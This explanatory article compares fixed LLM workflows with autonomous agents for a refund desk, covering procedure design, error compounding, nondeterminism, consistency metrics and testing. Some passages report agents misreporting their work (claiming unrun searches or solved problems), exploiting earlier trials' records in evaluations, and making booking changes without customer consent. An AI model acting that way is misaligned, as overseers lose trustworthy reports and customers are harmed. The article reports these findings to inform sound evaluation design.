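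Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, keep the order of the steps outside the model but let the model do the work, including the tool calls. The developer first rewrites the organisation's standard operating procedure (SOP) in stricter language, using MUST, SHOULD and MAY as an internet standards document defines them. In early experiments, adding these words alone had almost no effect. The rewriting helped once each step also named the exact tool and its inputs, gave decision thresholds and covered edge cases. A step for the refund desk might read: "You MUST call search_orders with the customer's number. If more than one order matches, you MUST ask which one she means."

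The developer then puts the steps on a server. The model's prompt names the procedure, forbids improvisation and requires the model to start by calling the `run_sop` tool, which returns a single instruction. After the model carries it out and reports the result in a structured record, the server sends the next instruction. The model decides how to carry out the current step but can't see later ones.

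The server relies on the model's report that a step is finished. As Schabert and Peters describe it, the server withholds instructions but not tools, so a model that has the payment tool could pay during step two or report a search it never made. In their trials, such shortcuts became rare but did not disappear. A shop that wanted a firmer guarantee could keep the payment tool locked until the trace contains a search and a policy check.

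This design works badly for procedures that require looking ahead. Suppose step three is to refuse claims made after 30 days, and step four makes an exception for recalled products. A clerk with the whole document will find the exception, but a model that has received only step three will refuse the claim. Schabert and Peters ran into a related problem in a pilot. A customer service procedure listed the test for escalating a case before the test for treating it as resolved, and the model escalated cases it should have resolved. The step records showed where the runs went wrong, and a second AI system reordered the tests within a minute.

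A badly written procedure therefore repeatedly produces the same wrong result, because the model can't compensate for one step by reading another. The server also can't yet use a tool's result to select the next step, which the two researchers leave for future work, so any branch has to be written into the text of a step for the model to interpret. The design was also two to three times as expensive in their trials, because the system sent the growing conversation again at every step.

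### A plan written before the run

In plan-then-execute, the model writes the steps itself, but it must write them all before any of them runs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) divides the system into a planner and an executor. The planner, usually a capable model, produces a structured list with a task and a tool in each entry. For the cracked kettle, the list might be to search the orders, check the policy, make a payment and send a message. The executor then works through the list. It can be a simple loop in code, a smaller model that fills in the inputs for each tool, or a complete agent that gets one entry at a time.

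The developer can check the plan before any money moves. A few lines of code could reject any plan that contains a payment without an earlier policy check. A person or a second model can also check the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving an automated checker a different prompt or model from the planner's, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. They also recommend giving the executor only the tools it needs for the current step.

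The design is valued mainly for security, since text returned by a tool during the run can't add steps to a finished plan. The refund desk gets less of this protection because the planner has to read a stranger's message before it can plan.

Plans often fail because they are written before the early steps return any results. The planner may write "refund the kettle" before a step shows that the customer bought two. An executor that follows the plan rigidly will then either stop or refund the wrong one. The developer can let the planner revise the remaining steps after each result, which solves this problem but makes the route unpredictable again. *LLM-as-Code* also objects to the design because a model writes the plan, so if the plan leaves out the policy check, the executor will leave it out too.

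The system also needs a way to make the model follow its plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave agents their own plans in the prompt and then checked whether they followed them. On three of the four benchmarks, the agents carried out the steps in the declared order in fewer than half of the runs.

Oota and colleagues therefore built a separate executor for each of four kinds of plan. One follows a fixed list. Another revises the list after every step, and a third has an orchestrator hand out subgoals to workers. The fourth, which they call search, writes several candidate plans, carries out all of them and keeps the run that a judging model rates highest. Search makes sense when the system can throw away its failed attempts. If it used the shop's live payment tool, it could refund the customer once for every candidate plan.

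### The whole procedure in the prompt

The developer can also give the model the complete procedure and let it keep track of its own progress. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) did this for travel booking, technical support and insurance claims. The prompts list numbered steps and the possible routes at each decision point. In the travel prompt, for example, missing information leads to step 4 and complete information to step 6. The prompt ends with instructions to work from the first step through to an end state, pick routes based on the conversation and never mention step numbers.

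The model decides at every turn which step it has reached and whether to move on, go back or cover two steps at once. This suits customers who don't tell their story in order. If a customer's first message includes her order number and a photo of the lid, the model can skip asking for them.

Dennis and colleagues compared this design with a LangGraph version in which each step had its own short prompt and an extra model call chose the route at every decision point. The extra calls sometimes chose badly, so some conversations skipped a phase and others looped. In one insurance case, a man who had hit a deer had to repeat information he had already given, and the system never settled his claim. Dennis and colleagues conclude that orchestration itself causes these failures.

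That conclusion is broader than their comparison supports. Their LangGraph version stores the possible routes in code but relies on a model to choose among them. The refund chain chooses by comparing two dates, so it can't take the wrong route by misreading a conversation. The failures they describe are evidence against dividing a conversation among narrow prompts, but much weaker evidence against conditions written in code. Their procedures also involved only conversation. They acknowledge that an orchestrator may still help when a system has to use tools and keep outside records up to date, as a refund system does.

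When the procedure is only in the prompt, nothing outside the model records which steps it has completed. If the customer writes "I'm well within the 30 days", the model may treat the policy check as done. It may also approve the refund correctly without looking up the order, which is an ungrounded answer. Schabert and Peters found many ungrounded answers on one of their procedures when the model had the full text in its prompt. According to *LLM-as-Code*, models given a long list of rules tend to stop following rules about sequence before rules about naming, because following a sequence requires tracking the current step.

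The two studies also differ on cost, so a developer can't assume that shorter instructions will be cheaper. In Dennis and colleagues' study, sending the whole procedure with every call made conversations 30 to 40 percent more expensive than in the LangGraph version. Schabert and Peters found the one-step-at-a-time design more expensive, probably because their server adds calls while the conversation keeps growing.

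### The agent loop

In an autonomous agent, the developer can leave out the procedure altogether and supply a goal, some tools and a limit.

```
function refund_agent(message, customer):
    tools = [search_orders, fetch_policy, pay_refund, send_message]
    history = ["Goal: resolve this request", customer, message]
    repeat at most 20 times:                  # turn limit
        action = ask_model(history, tools)    # the model chooses
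        if action == "finished": return       # stopping rule
        result = run(action)
        history.add(action, result)
    hand_to_person(history)
```

Each pass through the loop is one turn, and the history carries every earlier result into the next turn. If the model asks the customer which kettle she means, her answer also counts as a result. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this cycle by its common name, ReAct, because the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

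The agent's loop has nine lines of code and the refund chain has eleven. The gap is small because the chain passes every exception to a person instead of handling each in its own branch. The loop needs no new branches for exceptions, though the developer might add a tool or extend the goal. Only the goal and the tool names are specific to refunds, so the same loop could book flights if the developer replaced them.

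The chain's behaviour is much easier to describe than the agent's. The chain either hands the case to a person or pays the full price and confirms it. In each turn, the agent can call any of four tools or finish. Even ignoring the inputs and counting only the order of the tools, there are 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 different possible runs with a limit of five turns, and about 1.5 trillion with a limit of 20.

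Almost none of these tool sequences will ever occur. With the full procedure in the prompt, the models that Schabert and Peters tested averaged between 7 and 20 different sequences per procedure. But the loop allows all the others, including the many in which the agent pays before it looks at the policy.

Agents tend to fail in certain ways. Del Rosario and colleagues note that an agent can get stuck after a tool call fails and keep repeating the same call. An agent can also finish too early, because the loop ends when the model writes that it is finished, without any check. *LLM-as-Code* describes coding agents that report a problem as solved before the tests have run. As the history grows, each turn costs more than the last, and the model may lose track of facts from the beginning.

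A few extra lines of code help with most of these problems. The loop can stop when the same call fails twice, and reject "finished" until the shop's records show a refund, a refusal or a handover to a clerk. The last line of the pseudocode passes on the whole history because an agent that reaches its limit may already have paid the refund, and the clerk who takes over needs to know that.

The developer can also move the gate from the sequence of steps into the tool. Suppose `pay_refund` itself looks up the order and rejects it if the customer received it more than 30 days ago or the shop has already refunded it. The agent could then call `pay_refund` at any point in any of those sequences without breaking either rule. The check takes about as many lines as the gate in the chain, so the agent's code is no longer shorter than the chain's, but the developer doesn't have to foresee the steps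 that lead to the payment.

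## Predicting how a run will go

A shop may want to predict which steps a system will take to handle a refund request, whether the customer will get the right result, how long the run will take and what it will cost, or whether the same request would end the same way tomorrow. People call all of these predictability, but a system can have one without the others. The refund chain pays twice whenever a customer writes twice, so anyone who reads the code can predict both the steps and the mistake. An agent might search, check and write to the customer in a different order each time and still refund the right amount.

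The code of a fixed workflow sets the possible paths before the run, which also limits cost and duration. The refund chain, for example, makes at most two model calls, though either call can be slow. The model may still mislabel a message, or label the same message differently next week, so the code can't guarantee a correct result, but it does limit what a wrong label can lead to.

### Small errors over many steps

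Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that steps fail independently of one another, and that one failure ruins the result. Two steps then both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, three with *p* × *p* × *p*, and so on. For *n* steps:

success = *p*ⁿ

In a hypothetical example where each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, a five-step workflow would succeed in 90.4 percent of runs (0.98⁵), and an agent that takes twelve turns would succeed in 78.5 percent (0.98¹²). Schluntz and Zhang warned about this compounding error.

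But a failed step doesn't always ruin the run. If an agent searches for a mistyped order number and finds nothing, it can search again. Suppose the system catches and repairs 70 percent of errors. The chance that a step leaves a lasting error then falls from 2 percent to 0.6 percent (0.02 × 0.3), so the workflow succeeds in 97.0 percent of runs (0.994⁵) and the agent in 93.0 percent (0.994¹²). An agent that repairs most of its errors can therefore succeed more often than a workflow without checks, even with more than twice as many steps. The two succeed equally often when the agent repairs about 58 percent of its errors.

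The workflow with equally good checks is still more accurate than the agent, but only on requests it was built for. Suppose 15 percent of requests fit no written path, like the one from the customer with two kettles. The agent attempts every request, but the workflow passes that 15 percent to a person. It completes the other 85 percent and gets 97.0 percent of those right.

| Invented example | Fixed workflow, 5 steps | Autonomous agent, 12 turns |
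|---|---|---|
| Success without repair | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| Success with 70% of errors repaired | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Share of all requests it gets right, with repair | 82.5% | 93.0% |
| Share of all requests it gets wrong, with repair | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| Share it passes to a person | 15% | 0% |

Out of 1,000 requests, the agent correctly settles about 105 more than the workflow and gets about 45 more wrong. Whether the shop should prefer the agent depends on what a wrong refund costs compared with a clerk's time.

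### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Real errors aren't independent, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose each step succeeds 99.5 percent of the time on nine requests out of ten, and 84.5 percent of the time on the tenth. The average is still 98 percent, but the twelve-turn agent without repair now succeeds on 86.1 percent of requests instead of 78.5 percent. Many of the errors fall on the same few runs, and a run that has already failed can't fail again. When difficulty varies between requests, putting the average *p* into the formula underestimates how often long runs succeed.

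One error can also cause others. Dennis and colleagues describe how their orchestrated insurance system could misclassify a claim at intake, then ask the wrong questions, reach the wrong decision about coverage and leave the claim unresolved. The formula counts the run as failed after the first mistake, so the later ones don't lower the success rate further, but they do make repair harder. The later steps are consistent with the wrong claim type, so comparing them with one another won't reveal the original mistake.

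The repair rate is therefore the least certain number in the example, and the agent's success depends on it more than the workflow's does. If the repair rate is 30 percent instead of 70, the agent's success rate falls to 84.4 percent. Some errors can't be repaired at all, such as a payment to the wrong person who keeps the money.

Evidence on how well agents recover from errors is mixed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, injected tool and login failures into agents' runs, and most of the 15 models they tested lost little accuracy. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, sorted the failed runs of 14 models on business tasks by their main fault. In about 80 percent of those runs, on average, the agent's main fault was not recovering from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup, and it sometimes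 carried on as if the action had worked. That figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how many errors the agents did repair. The kind of error may also matter, since a retry fixes a timeout but an unmet precondition requires a different plan.

Steps also differ in difficulty, so the general formula multiplies their individual success rates. One weak step can largely determine the result. For example, four steps at 99.9 percent and one at 80 percent succeed together 79.7 percent of the time. In the refund workflow, code handles three of the five steps. If that code never fails and the two model calls each succeed 98 percent of the time, the workflow succeeds 96.0 percent of the time even without repair, so the 90.4 percent above is too low.

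The coverage figures make the workflow look better than it is, because they assume that it recognises every request it can't handle. A misfit can look like an ordinary question, as it did when the customer asked whether he could glue his cracked lid. If the workflow fails to recognise about 30 percent of the misfits and answers them wrongly, it makes as many mistakes as the agent, on roughly 7 percent of all requests. But the agent's 93 percent success rate also depends on an assumption, that unusual requests are no harder than common ones. If the agent got only 70 percent of the unusual requests right, its overall success rate would fall to 89.6 percent.

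### Cost and duration

*Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) extends the product formula to time and cost. When steps run in sequence, their success rates multiply and their expected durations add up. When two steps run in parallel, the stage lasts as long as the slower one. If two parallel calls are each right 98 percent of the time, the stage succeeds in 96.0 percent of runs when it needs both answers to be right, and in 99.96 percent when one right answer is enough. Reaching 99.96 percent requires some way to tell which answer is right.

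Yang and Zhu give the reliability of two steps repeated *K* times as (ρ₁ρ₂)ᴷ, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the steps' success rates, so every extra round lowers the chance of success. The formula makes sense if each round must be right, but it doesn't describe a write-and-review loop, where later rounds are meant to correct earlier ones.

Their model also treats the reliability of a single call as something the developer can buy. If a call spends *X* tokens on reasoning and *L* on its answer, its reliability is

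(1 − e^(−α*X*)) × (1 − e^(−β*L*))

where α and β set how quickly extra tokens help. Each further token helps less than the one before. Given a fixed budget, Yang and Zhu show that the developer should give more answer tokens to the calls that improve slowly. In their numerical example, five calls share 12,000 answer tokens. Leaving the reasoning factor aside, their formulas give an overall reliability of about 61 percent for an equal split and 74 percent for the best one, in which the slowest call to improve gets about 4,200 tokens and the fastest fewer than 1,300.

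These are toy numbers, and Yang and Zhu don't test whether real models follow the curve. A one-word label for a refund request doesn't become more accurate by getting longer. Still, the model illustrates how a known path lets the developer set a budget for each step before the run starts.

Before a run, an agent's developer knows only the worst case, which the turn limit sets. When Rabanser and colleagues had agents repeat tasks, the number of tokens the agents used varied widely, particularly on general assistant tasks that required browsing the web and using files. For most models, costs also became less predictable as tasks got harder.

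A long run isn't necessarily thorough, either. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse company data, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 82 model calls per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 197 and Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 250, but neither scored higher. More than half of what Muse Spark spent on the data warehouse went to tasks on which it scored below 5 out of 100.

### Why the same request can end differently

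*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces the variation to several layers of a system, of which sampling is the best known. At each step, a model computes a score for every token it could write next and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws one token at random, using a pseudo-random number generator. If a developer fixes the generator's starting value, or seed, and everything else stays the same, the draws repeat exactly.

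Temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. If a developer sets it to zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. This should make the output repeatable, but it often doesn't because the scores can change slightly.

The reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Language models perform enormous numbers of such additions. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, a provider's server may process a request together with other users' requests, and the size of that batch affects how the server splits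 up the sums. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

Nearly all hosted models give varying output mainly because the batch size changes with the load on the server, according to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison. The shop can't remove this variation because it depends on how many other people are using the model at that moment. The lab wrote software that keeps the order of the sums the same for every batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this software gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model but cut throughput by about 61.5 percent, and a later version by the SGLang team reduced the loss to about 34 percent.

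A different token matters more in an agent because it can change the next tool call and, through that call's result, every later turn. In the refund chain, it might change a label or the wording of the reply, but the same code runs afterwards.

Runs of both designs also vary for reasons outside the model. The order database may list a parcel as in transit in the morning and delivered in the afternoon. A search may retrieve a newer version of the refund policy, or a timeout may trigger a retry. To replay a run exactly, a developer needs the documents, tool results and software versions as well as the seed.

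Even a perfectly repeatable system may treat differently worded messages differently, and customers rarely send identical messages. Rabanser and colleagues had a model rephrase each task's instructions without changing their meaning. Many of the tested models that handled technical faults well did noticeably worse on some of the new wordings.

### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent handles the same cases well every time or handles all of them erratically. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k to distinguish the two. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks, whereas pass@k, which researchers use for code generation, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

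To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times, counts the *c* successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If four of five runs succeed, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 for that task is 60 percent.

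In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task eight times in a row, was below 25 percent. If its chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2 percent. So its successes were concentrated in tasks it solved nearly every time.

Newer models are also much less likely to succeed on every repeated attempt than on a single one. Li and colleagues ran 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of single attempts and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5 percent of tasks (pass^20). For Kimi-K3, the best of the open-weight models before the team's own training, the figures were 57.4 and 17.6 percent, so the gap between the two models grew from 9 points to 30. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides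 pass^k by the single-attempt rate to separate consistency from ability. That ratio is 0.71 for Opus 5 and 0.31 for Kimi-K3.

In both tests a second model plays the customer, and its wording varies between runs, so the agent doesn't get exactly the same input each time. This is realistic for a refund desk, but it mixes variation in the customer's wording with variation in the agent's behavior. Faulty tasks can also distort the results. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass by leaving the right records even if it never asked the customer to confirm, so pass^k is a weak measure of whether the agent followed the required steps.

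Researchers disagree somewhat about whether consistency is improving. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability across models released over 24 months, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In *BC-Bench* (2026), a test based on business software, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average success rate in bug fixing 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.5's, and a pass^5 11.9 points higher. Part of the difference comes from the measures. Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency on each task as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04. A model that always succeeds at tasks its predecessor always failed would therefore have a higher pass^k but the same consistency score on those tasks.

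Averages are much easier to predict than single runs. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, each model's overall score varied by only 1 to 2 percentage points across three repetitions. If the mix of requests stayed the same, a shop with thousands of requests could probably forecast how many would go wrong this month, but it couldn't predict which customers would be affected.

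Failures are less troublesome when they are easy to see. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the screens and menus in cars. It ran each of six tests five times and never reached contradictory verdicts. Results varied mainly because some runs hit a limit and stopped without a verdict. Software can easily detect these runs and pass them to a person. Failures were harder to detect in the business agents that Li and colleagues studied, because many failed runs ended normally after valid actions.

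Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, looked for warning signs within runs. He tested six models, all now old, on 19 tasks, running each task ten times with tools that always returned the same result for the same input. The agents chose similar tools in a similar order but varied more in the inputs they gave them. Where the order was most stable, 90.2 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent where it was less stable. Differences in the inputs didn't predict failure, and Yagubyan calls them benign. That may be true of the wording of a search, but at the refund desk the inputs include the order number. In *τ-bench*, wrong inputs or wrong information given to the customer caused more than half of the failures that Yao and colleagues examined.

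### When the model changes

Each of these measurements applies to a particular version of a model, and a newer version isn't always better at a given job. *ContractBench* (2026) reports success rates of 70.7 percent for GPT-5, 48.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 74.8 percent for GPT-5.2 on the same tasks. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 58.3 percent of the tasks in single attempts, while the older GPT-5.4 solved 65.4 percent.

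Updating the model in a fixed workflow does not change the order of the steps, but it can change what each model call returns. If the new version writes "item arrived broken" where the code requires "damaged goods", the gate sends every such case to a person, and the shop will notice within hours. If it classifies vaguer complaints as damage, the shop pays more refunds and may not notice for months. Updating an agent's model can have the same effects and can also change which tools the agent uses, in what order and for how many turns.

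The compounding formula suggests that an update will also change an agent's success rate more than a workflow's. In the invented example without repair, an update that raises the success rate of each step from 98 to 99 percent improves the five-step workflow from 90.4 to 95.1 percent and the twelve-turn agent from 78.5 to 88.6 percent. If the update lowers the rate for each step to 97 percent, the workflow drops to 85.9 percent and the agent to 69.4 percent.

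## Testing a fixed workflow and testing an agent

A model update can change how either design behaves, so the shop has to test its refund system before launch and after every change. In a workflow, the developer can test the parts one at a time and then run every path through the code. An agent has too many possible paths for that, so the developer runs it many times and estimates how often it fails.

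Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines terms that apply to both fixed workflows and agents. A task is a single test with a defined input and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader is the logic that scores the attempt, and the outcome is the state of the system's environment when the trial ends. An agent may write "your refund is on its way" without having issued the refund, so a grader should check the payment records.

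### Testing the workflow part by part

The developer first tests the model calls. For the step that classifies messages, clerks label a few hundred old messages with the right type and product, and the developer compares the model's answers with theirs. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough, because a step that is right 97 percent of the time could still be wrong on half of the messages from customers who dropped the kettle themselves, and those errors cost the shop money.

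The developer next tests the gates, which are deterministic code. The refund gate's three conditions (the label, the number of matching orders and the delivery date) have eight combinations, and only one should lead to payment. The developer can quickly test all eight, along with deliveries exactly 30 and 31 days old.

The developer then runs every branch. A real model might take many attempts to produce the label that leads to a rare branch, so Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, replace the model with a mock that returns a reply written in advance. If the mock always returns "technical question", every run takes that branch, and a line of test code can confirm from the trace that the program never called the payment tool. The team, from BMW and Amazon Web Services, recommends many small tests of single parts, fewer tests of how the parts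 connect, and fewest of the whole system, because it is hard to locate the fault when a whole-system test fails.

The last stage runs the whole workflow on real messages with the real model. It catches steps that pass their own tests but fail on the previous step's output. Suppose the developer tested the order search by typing "kettle". In the full workflow, the model names the product as "electric kettle, cracked lid", so the search finds nothing and the gate sends an easy case to a clerk. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed research and practitioners' records and found a similar pattern, in which gains measured in one layer of a system often don't improve the final result. The developer can make the separate tests more realistic by saving each step's output from full runs and using it as test input for the next step.

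Running every path still doesn't find a path the developer forgot to write. A test would expose the refund chain's double payments only if someone thought to send two messages about the same order and kept the first refund in the test database.

### Testing the agent by its results

The developer can test an agent's tools separately, since they are ordinary functions, but the agent has no coded sequence of steps to test. Instead, the developer gives the agent tasks, each with a starting state. For example, the test database might hold two kettle orders for a customer whose message doesn't say which one arrived broken. A second model can play the customer and answer the agent's questions.

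The developer also writes down the acceptable end states. In one, the shop has refunded the broken kettle once, at full price, and told the customer. In another, the agent has passed the case to a clerk without issuing a refund. Refunding the wrong kettle, or both kettles, counts as a failure.

Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. It recommends keeping a known correct solution to each task, which proves that the task can be solved and that the graders accept a correct answer. It also recommends testing cases in which the agent shouldn't act. If every test customer deserves a refund, a developer who tunes the agent on those tests may produce one that refunds everyone. Between 20 and 50 simple tasks based on real failures are enough to start.

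Each trial runs in a sandbox with a fresh copy of the starting state. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials. At the refund desk, a refund recorded in the first trial could make the agent refuse a valid claim in the second.

Code can score most outcomes by checking the records, and it shouldn't rely on the agent's claim to have finished. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs in which four models attempted 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an independent check found that it had solved only 44 percent.

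Some answers have no single correct wording, so a test can't reliably check them against a fixed text. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests testing relations that should hold between runs. For example, wording the same complaint more politely should lead to the same refund.

Scoring the trace is harder. Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. Graders can also be too strict about outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The same model first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive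 harness, the score rose to 95 percent.

But a grader that ignores the steps an agent took can miss skipped checks. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) used the airline tasks from *τ-bench*, where the policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. Sikaroudi instructed the simulated customers to push back the first time the agent asked, with words such as "just do it and stop asking". An agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 then made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, and one running on GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. In the first round with Haiku, 13 tasks involved such a change, and *τ-bench* gave full marks to eight of them because the bookings ended up as expected. The Haiku agent always waited for the "yes" when customers were cooperative, so testing with only cooperative customers would not have revealed the problem.

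A grader can avoid both kinds of mistake by requiring only the steps that the shop needs for their own sake. Anthropic's example of a grader for a refund agent does roughly this. It requires an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation, and limits the run to ten turns. It also checks the refund's status in the records and has a model judge whether the agent based its answer on the policy it had fetched. For the kettle, the grader should fail any trace in which the agent paid before checking the policy, but it should allow the agent to search the orders either before or after fetching the policy.

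Finally, someone reads the failed traces to see whether the agent or the grader was wrong. Traces can also show which part of the system failed. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of Anthropic's Research feature complained that it missed information that was easy to find. Until the team added tracing, it couldn't tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor choice of sources or broken tools. Some of the traces that passed are worth reading too, since the eight bookings changed without consent would be among them.

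### How many runs are enough

A workflow with three two-way branches has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, so the developer can test them all. An agent that picks one of 10 tools in each of 12 turns has 10¹² possible tool sequences. At one run per second, trying each once would take more than 31,000 years, so the developer can only test a sample.

A fixed workflow's testing advantage over an agent shrinks as the workflow grows, because each added two-way branch can double the number of paths. Twenty such branches in a row give more than a million paths. Running each path once tests only the code. The model's answers vary with the customer's wording, so the developer also has to sample the workflow's behaviour on differently worded requests.

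If a system fails in a share *f* of its runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with *n* clean runs at 95 percent confidence, the developer sets that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
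| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that passes 50 starter tasks once each could therefore fail on about one request in 17. For 300 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 percent if no run fails and about 1.6 percent if one does.

These limits apply only if the test requests resemble the real ones. Three hundred runs of the same kettle complaint reveal almost nothing about other complaints. Even a realistic mix tests unusual requests much less thoroughly than common ones. If 15 percent of requests are unusual, 300 runs include about 45 of them. If none of those 45 fails, the test shows only that the failure rate on unusual requests is below about 6.4 percent.

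Testing the steps separately doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the two model calls in the refund workflow fail independently, at rates *f*₁ and *f*₂. The chance that both calls pass 300 separate tests each is (1 − *f*₁)³⁰⁰ × (1 − *f*₂)³⁰⁰. If the workflow's code never fails, the chance that the whole workflow passes 300 runs is the same. The developer therefore needs 300 clean tests of each call to support the same 1 percent limit.

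Testing each step separately helps the developer locate faults and reuse results for steps that haven't changed. If the reply sometimes states the wrong amount, only the reply step's tests fail. After rewriting the reply prompt, the developer can repeat that step's 300 short calls and keep the 300 classifier results.

The classifier's test results can be reused only while its prompt, model version and settings stay the same and customers send the same mix of messages. A change to the classifier can also alter what later steps receive, so their old results may no longer apply even if their prompts haven't changed. Separate tests don't cover the connections between steps, which need new end-to-end runs after each change. Much less can be reused when testing an agent because each turn reads the history of all the earlier ones, and a new description of one tool could affect any turn.

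### Testing again after a change

A regression test checks that a system can still do what it did before. Anthropic distinguishes these tests from capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate and show where the agent needs to improve. Once the agent passes a capability test consistently, developers can add the test to the regression suite, where the pass rate should be close to 100 percent.

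Test results are hard to interpret when an agent's success rate is close to 100 percent but not quite there. If an agent succeeds in 98 percent of trials on each of 50 tasks, it will pass all 50 in a single round of testing only 36 percent of the time. A rule that every test must pass would block an unchanged agent almost two times out of three. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that could be due to chance.

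He estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 trials per task, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of missing the drop. Testing 50 tasks would take 5,000 runs. He puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at 5 to 15 dollars, so one regression check would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars.

A hundred trials is about right if the developer already knows that the old version succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the developer has to measure both versions, the standard formula gives about 217 trials of each. Large drops take far fewer trials to detect. In Bhardwaj's opening example, a provider silently updates the model and a support agent's routing accuracy falls from 93 to 71 percent. About 20 trials would usually reveal a drop of that size.

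Developers can also make each trial more informative. Jarmak recommends running both versions on the same tasks and comparing them task by task, so that differences in task difficulty don't obscure the result. Bhardwaj uses a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and reports that it cut the number of trials by 78 percent in his three scenarios. He also claims savings of 100 percent for checks on recorded traces. This holds for the checks themselves, but a trace of the old version can't show what a new model will do.

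Recorded traces are more useful when developers rerun part of the system. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then replay an incident with some of the recorded outputs and run new code for the rest. In one of the paper's incidents, the agent used the order number as the refund amount, as in a refund of 4,417 euros for order 4417. The replay sends the model's original request to the new payment tool, which now has a spending cap. The test passes if the tool rejects the request. The team can repeat the test after every code change without paying for a model call.

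To see how sensitive these tests are, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The partial replays detected 51 of them. Tests that replayed every recorded output, including the tool's, detected none because the changed code never ran. None of the changes that the partial replays missed let the recorded unsafe action through, but each recording covers only one input. Caps of 100 and 4,000 euros would both stop the 4,417-euro refund, so the test can't distinguish them. The evidence is also limited because the researchers built all six incidents themselves and simulated the model.

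To test a model update, the developer can run the new model on recorded tool results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes doing this for 50 past investigations and comparing the new model's verdicts with the old ones. The method works less well the more the new model's behaviour differs from the old model's, because the recording has no result for a search that the old model never made.

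A model update can make the tests obsolete. Tests that use mocks or replays still receive the old model's replies, so they'll pass even if the new model's labels no longer match the ones the code requires. The limit from 300 clean runs also applies only to the version that produced them. If the new model is much better, it may pass every task, so the suite can then no longer show which of two versions is stronger. Anthropic mentions that Qodo, a code review company, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because the company's single-step coding tests didn't capture the gains on longer tasks.

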